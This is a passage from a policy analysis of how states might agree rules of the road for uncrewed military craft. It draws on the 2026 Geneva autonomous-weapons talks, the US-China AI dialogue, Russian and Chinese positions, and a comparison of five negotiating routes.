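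In the nuclear vote, the United States, Britain and France opposed the resolution, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear weapons. They may have had several reasons, since the resolution covers whole communications systems instead of the decision to launch and looks forward to abolishing nuclear weapons. Even so, anyone drafting a code faces the risk that a government will reject a principle it has already adopted because the wording is not its own.

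### The Geneva weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026 a group of governmental experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement, after 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, he listed five main parts:

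- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon;
- a statement that humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement for human control and judgement, to ensure that users comply with the law of armed conflict;
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

States made concessions to reach consensus. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that the American and Russian delegations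 spent about 15 hours on their amendments and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

The change that matters most for encounters is that the experts narrowed the text from all international law to humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and so would not apply to two patrol boats that collide near a reef in peacetime. A text covering all international law could at least have touched on the law of the sea and the right of self-defence. Losing "predictability" matters too, because that is what a frigate captain most needs from an approaching boat. The chair said that people must still be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, but this helps a rival captain only if the weapon's owner shares that information.

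The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries wanted to finish negotiating binding rules within a year. The United States offered to draft non-binding guidelines over five years, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). On the first day, Russia objected to observers, including the European Union, and its objection pushed the discussion into informal sessions. Diplomats told The Guardian, as reported by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, that Russia had stalled on purpose while the American delegates looked for a compromise.

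The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, with a new two-year mandate for the experts. The dispute had narrowed to which verb to use. According to The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*, Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat presiding, said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the word as "develop". Its account comes from a French-language Swiss broadcaster, and the French *élaborer* can mean either, so the difference probably comes from translation. Antena 3 adds that states must elaborate the instrument "by consensus".

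The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one. According to the United Nations record, the parties told the experts in 2023 to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". According to press reports, the experts will now work on the instrument itself in 2027 and 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the instrument will address how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and that the experts will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. The article also quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding agreement was "still open; it's not closed".

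Support for binding rules grew quickly over the autumn. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states in favour of negotiations in August and 76 in September, and more than 95 countries spoke for a treaty during the conference. Sources disagree about some states' positions, however. WGCU lists France and Germany among the countries calling for a strict timetable for binding rules, while The Guardian lists both among those preferring a non-binding agreement. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Paris was seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures, which may explain the disagreement over France.

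### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments whose craft are most likely to cause a serious incident, also talked directly. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for incidents involving AI and a dialogue on AI in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. But President Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up." This need not rule out a code for encounters, because telling a rival which radio frequency a boat monitors does not reveal how its software works.

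An "AI incident" could be a cyberattack by a runaway program or a collision between autonomous boats, and the announcements did not make clear whether the new channel covers both. If a Chinese boat hit an American one, officers might have to choose between the AI channel, the military crisis line and the maritime consultations set up in 1998, and they could easily lose an hour doing so. A sentence in the planned memorandum naming uncrewed craft and the office responsible for them would avoid this delay.

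The maritime consultations are the obvious place to work out the details, because naval officers already use them to discuss actual encounters. But China suspended them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The two militaries met again in 2025. The Soviet and American navies continued their annual reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the Chinese suspension is a bad sign for any rule that depends on regular meetings.

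Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two days before the Geneva talks ended. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of military decisions.

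The evidence for a military agreement is one official's description in a television interview. That is weaker than the evidence for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, for which both governments published matching words. Bessent's two phrases also differ. Requiring a person to be involved in "any" military decision would prevent an autonomous boat from turning on its own to avoid a freighter, while a rule covering only "major" actions would probably not apply to a single boat firing at a speedboat. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the White House did not respond to a request for further comment.

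Both countries are still building autonomous military systems. Frudd notes that on 30 September, days after the Washington summit, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American use of AI and drones. Such a command could help a code of conduct work, because it would give Chinese officers a single American counterpart for all uncrewed craft.

### What China and Russia say they want

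Zhou Bo's February 2020 article shows that the idea of an INCSEA for new military technology has had a Chinese advocate from the start. Zhou was a serving officer, so his superiors presumably did not object, but his article was not a government proposal. Xi came somewhat closer to making one in September 2026. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he called for regular communication between the US and Chinese militaries to prevent crises and, on the same visit, urged Washington to oppose independence for Taiwan. Raising both issues on one visit fits Shugart's view that Beijing treats military contacts as part of a political bargain.

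China's diplomats are fairly open to new rules on weapons. Its delegate told the September meeting that China supports "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention". The Guardian counted China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. But China may accept only narrow rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed it as favouring a ban only on using autonomous weapons, which would leave it free to develop and build them.

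Russia opposes any new restrictions. Its delegate said in September that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing argument for adding to it. He accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide its form. He also called discussion in any other forum counterproductive.

These objections apply less to rules of the road, which limit no weapons and leave each state to organise control of its own craft as it likes. Russia has also been party to such agreements with the United States and other NATO members for half a century. Removing the word "manned" from INCSEA's definition of aircraft would require less of Moscow than any proposal under discussion in Geneva. Moscow would probably want something in return, such as rules on transponders and restricted airspace, the subjects of its two complaints about the American drone over the Black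 Sea. Washington could accept rules on transponders much more easily than rules on airspace.

### Five routes to a rule

States could adopt rules for encounters in at least five ways. The table gives rough estimates, assuming the text stays short.

| Route | Speed | Reach | Risk of defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral declaration | Weeks, once one government decides | One side of each encounter | The rival has promised nothing; the declarer can quietly stop |
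| Joint declaration by allies | Months | One side of more encounters | The same, though allies may hold each other to it |
| Amendment of a bilateral text | Under a year in good times, several years in bad | Both sides of the most dangerous encounters | Either side can answer a breach in kind or suspend the talks |
| Regional naval code | Probably years | Rivals and smaller navies; coastguards may stay outside | A breach costs reputation but little else |
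| UN instrument | After 2028 | Most states, but so far only in armed conflict | Hard to check, and the main military powers may not join |

Governments take much longer to decide they want rules than to write them. Negotiators settled INCSEA in two nine-day sessions, but the signing came more than four years after the first American proposal. The United States and China took ten months to add the air supplement to their 2014 memorandum. That supplement is the best precedent for uncrewed craft, because the two defence ministries would only have to extend a text they already accept.

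States could also negotiate a UN treaty faster than the table implies if they were willing. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty banning cluster munitions, told The Guardian that negotiators could finish one in 15 months.

An agreement's reach depends on which states sign it, not just how many. Suppose the United States, Japan and Australia declare that their uncrewed boats will follow CUES. The declaration would cover both boats only when two allies' boats meet, which is when trouble is least likely. When an American boat meets a Chinese one, it would cover only the American boat, however many allies had signed. A supplement signed by just the United States and China would cover both. The joint declaration would still help, because a Chinese captain would not have to learn a different passing distance for each ally's boats.

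A regional code has the advantage of including states such as the Philippines, whose coastguards and navies often meet Chinese ships. China has also agreed to a regional code before, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). It might be less likely to suspect an American trap if all the region's navies drafted the new code together. But the code would also have to cover coastguards and fishing fleets, which navies usually do not command.

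Larger groups find unanimity harder. If each of *n* states independently accepts a text with probability *a*, the chance that all of them accept it is

*a*ⁿ

If each state has a 99% chance of agreeing (*a* = 99%), two states have a 98% chance of reaching agreement, the 21 participants in CUES have an 81% chance, and the 128 parties to the weapons convention have a 28% chance. Governments do not decide at random, however. The main objectors in Geneva were states that are developing these weapons, and they would be no easier to persuade about weapons in a smaller group. A smaller group helps because navies can leave the weapons out and discuss only how their boats should behave.

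In a bilateral agreement, each side has some power to punish a breach, because a navy that jams its rival's boats can expect the rival to jam its boats in return. A small navy in a regional code has little such power, because ignoring the steering rules near Chinese ships would endanger its own sailors as much as anyone else. It can complain to the other members, but they may not take its side. A UN instrument has the same weakness on a larger scale.

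The routes can follow one another, as Shugart's three packages do. After a declaration, officers could take its text to the maritime consultations as a draft supplement. If the supplement worked, the two navies could propose adding it to CUES. To ease Chinese suspicion of rules written in Washington, American officials could show Chinese officers the draft beforehand and change something at their request.

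### Could a code do harm?

Campaigners have long suspected that codes of conduct are a way to avoid binding law. At the 2021 review conference, the United States proposed spending two years on a "code of conduct" for developing and using autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch objected that voluntary measures would help bring the weapons into widespread use, and the proposal won little support. The objection was fair, because the code and the treaty would have covered the same ground. It applies less to a rule on passing distances, because no treaty under discussion in Geneva would contain one.

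A vague code could still keep states from agreeing on a specific one, because leaders can announce a principle quickly and then treat the subject as dealt with. Something like this may have happened in November 2026, when American delegates in Geneva mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control but would not commit to a binding treaty. States can probably best guard against this by attaching the details to the principle from the start, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the annexes to their 1989 agreement.

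Another worry is that each new code brings a new forum. States already discuss military AI in the Geneva experts' group, the General Assembly, the REAIM summits and the US-China dialogue. Small foreign ministries struggle to send anyone to all of these, and a government that dislikes one forum can say it prefers another. In 2023, for example, Russia said the General Assembly resolution would undermine the experts' work.

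Leaving a blocked forum can also be the only way to make progress. Countries frustrated by the consensus rule negotiated the landmine ban outside the UN process, and states did the same with cluster munitions in 2008. WGCU notes that the United States never ratified the landmine treaty but, over time, stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as an alternative forum for autonomous weapons.

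That approach suits bans better than rules of the road. If 100 states give up a weapon, the world has fewer of them even if the great powers keep theirs. But a code for how patrol boats should pass each other does little for the encounters that worry people most if China and the United States stay out, even if 100 other states agree to it. A naval code also need not compete with the Geneva talks, because officers can negotiate it in meetings they already hold.

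The last objection is that a code binds only those who choose to comply. This is less of a problem for steering rules than for a rule against firing first, since players in the CNAS exercise thought steering rules worth following even if the other side did not. Making a code legally binding does not guarantee compliance, as the border agreements between India and China showed. A complaints procedure like INCSEA's would probably help more, and the yearly assessment under the 2014 US-China memorandum could provide one. The two governments could add uncrewed craft to that agenda without a new treaty or a public concession by either side.
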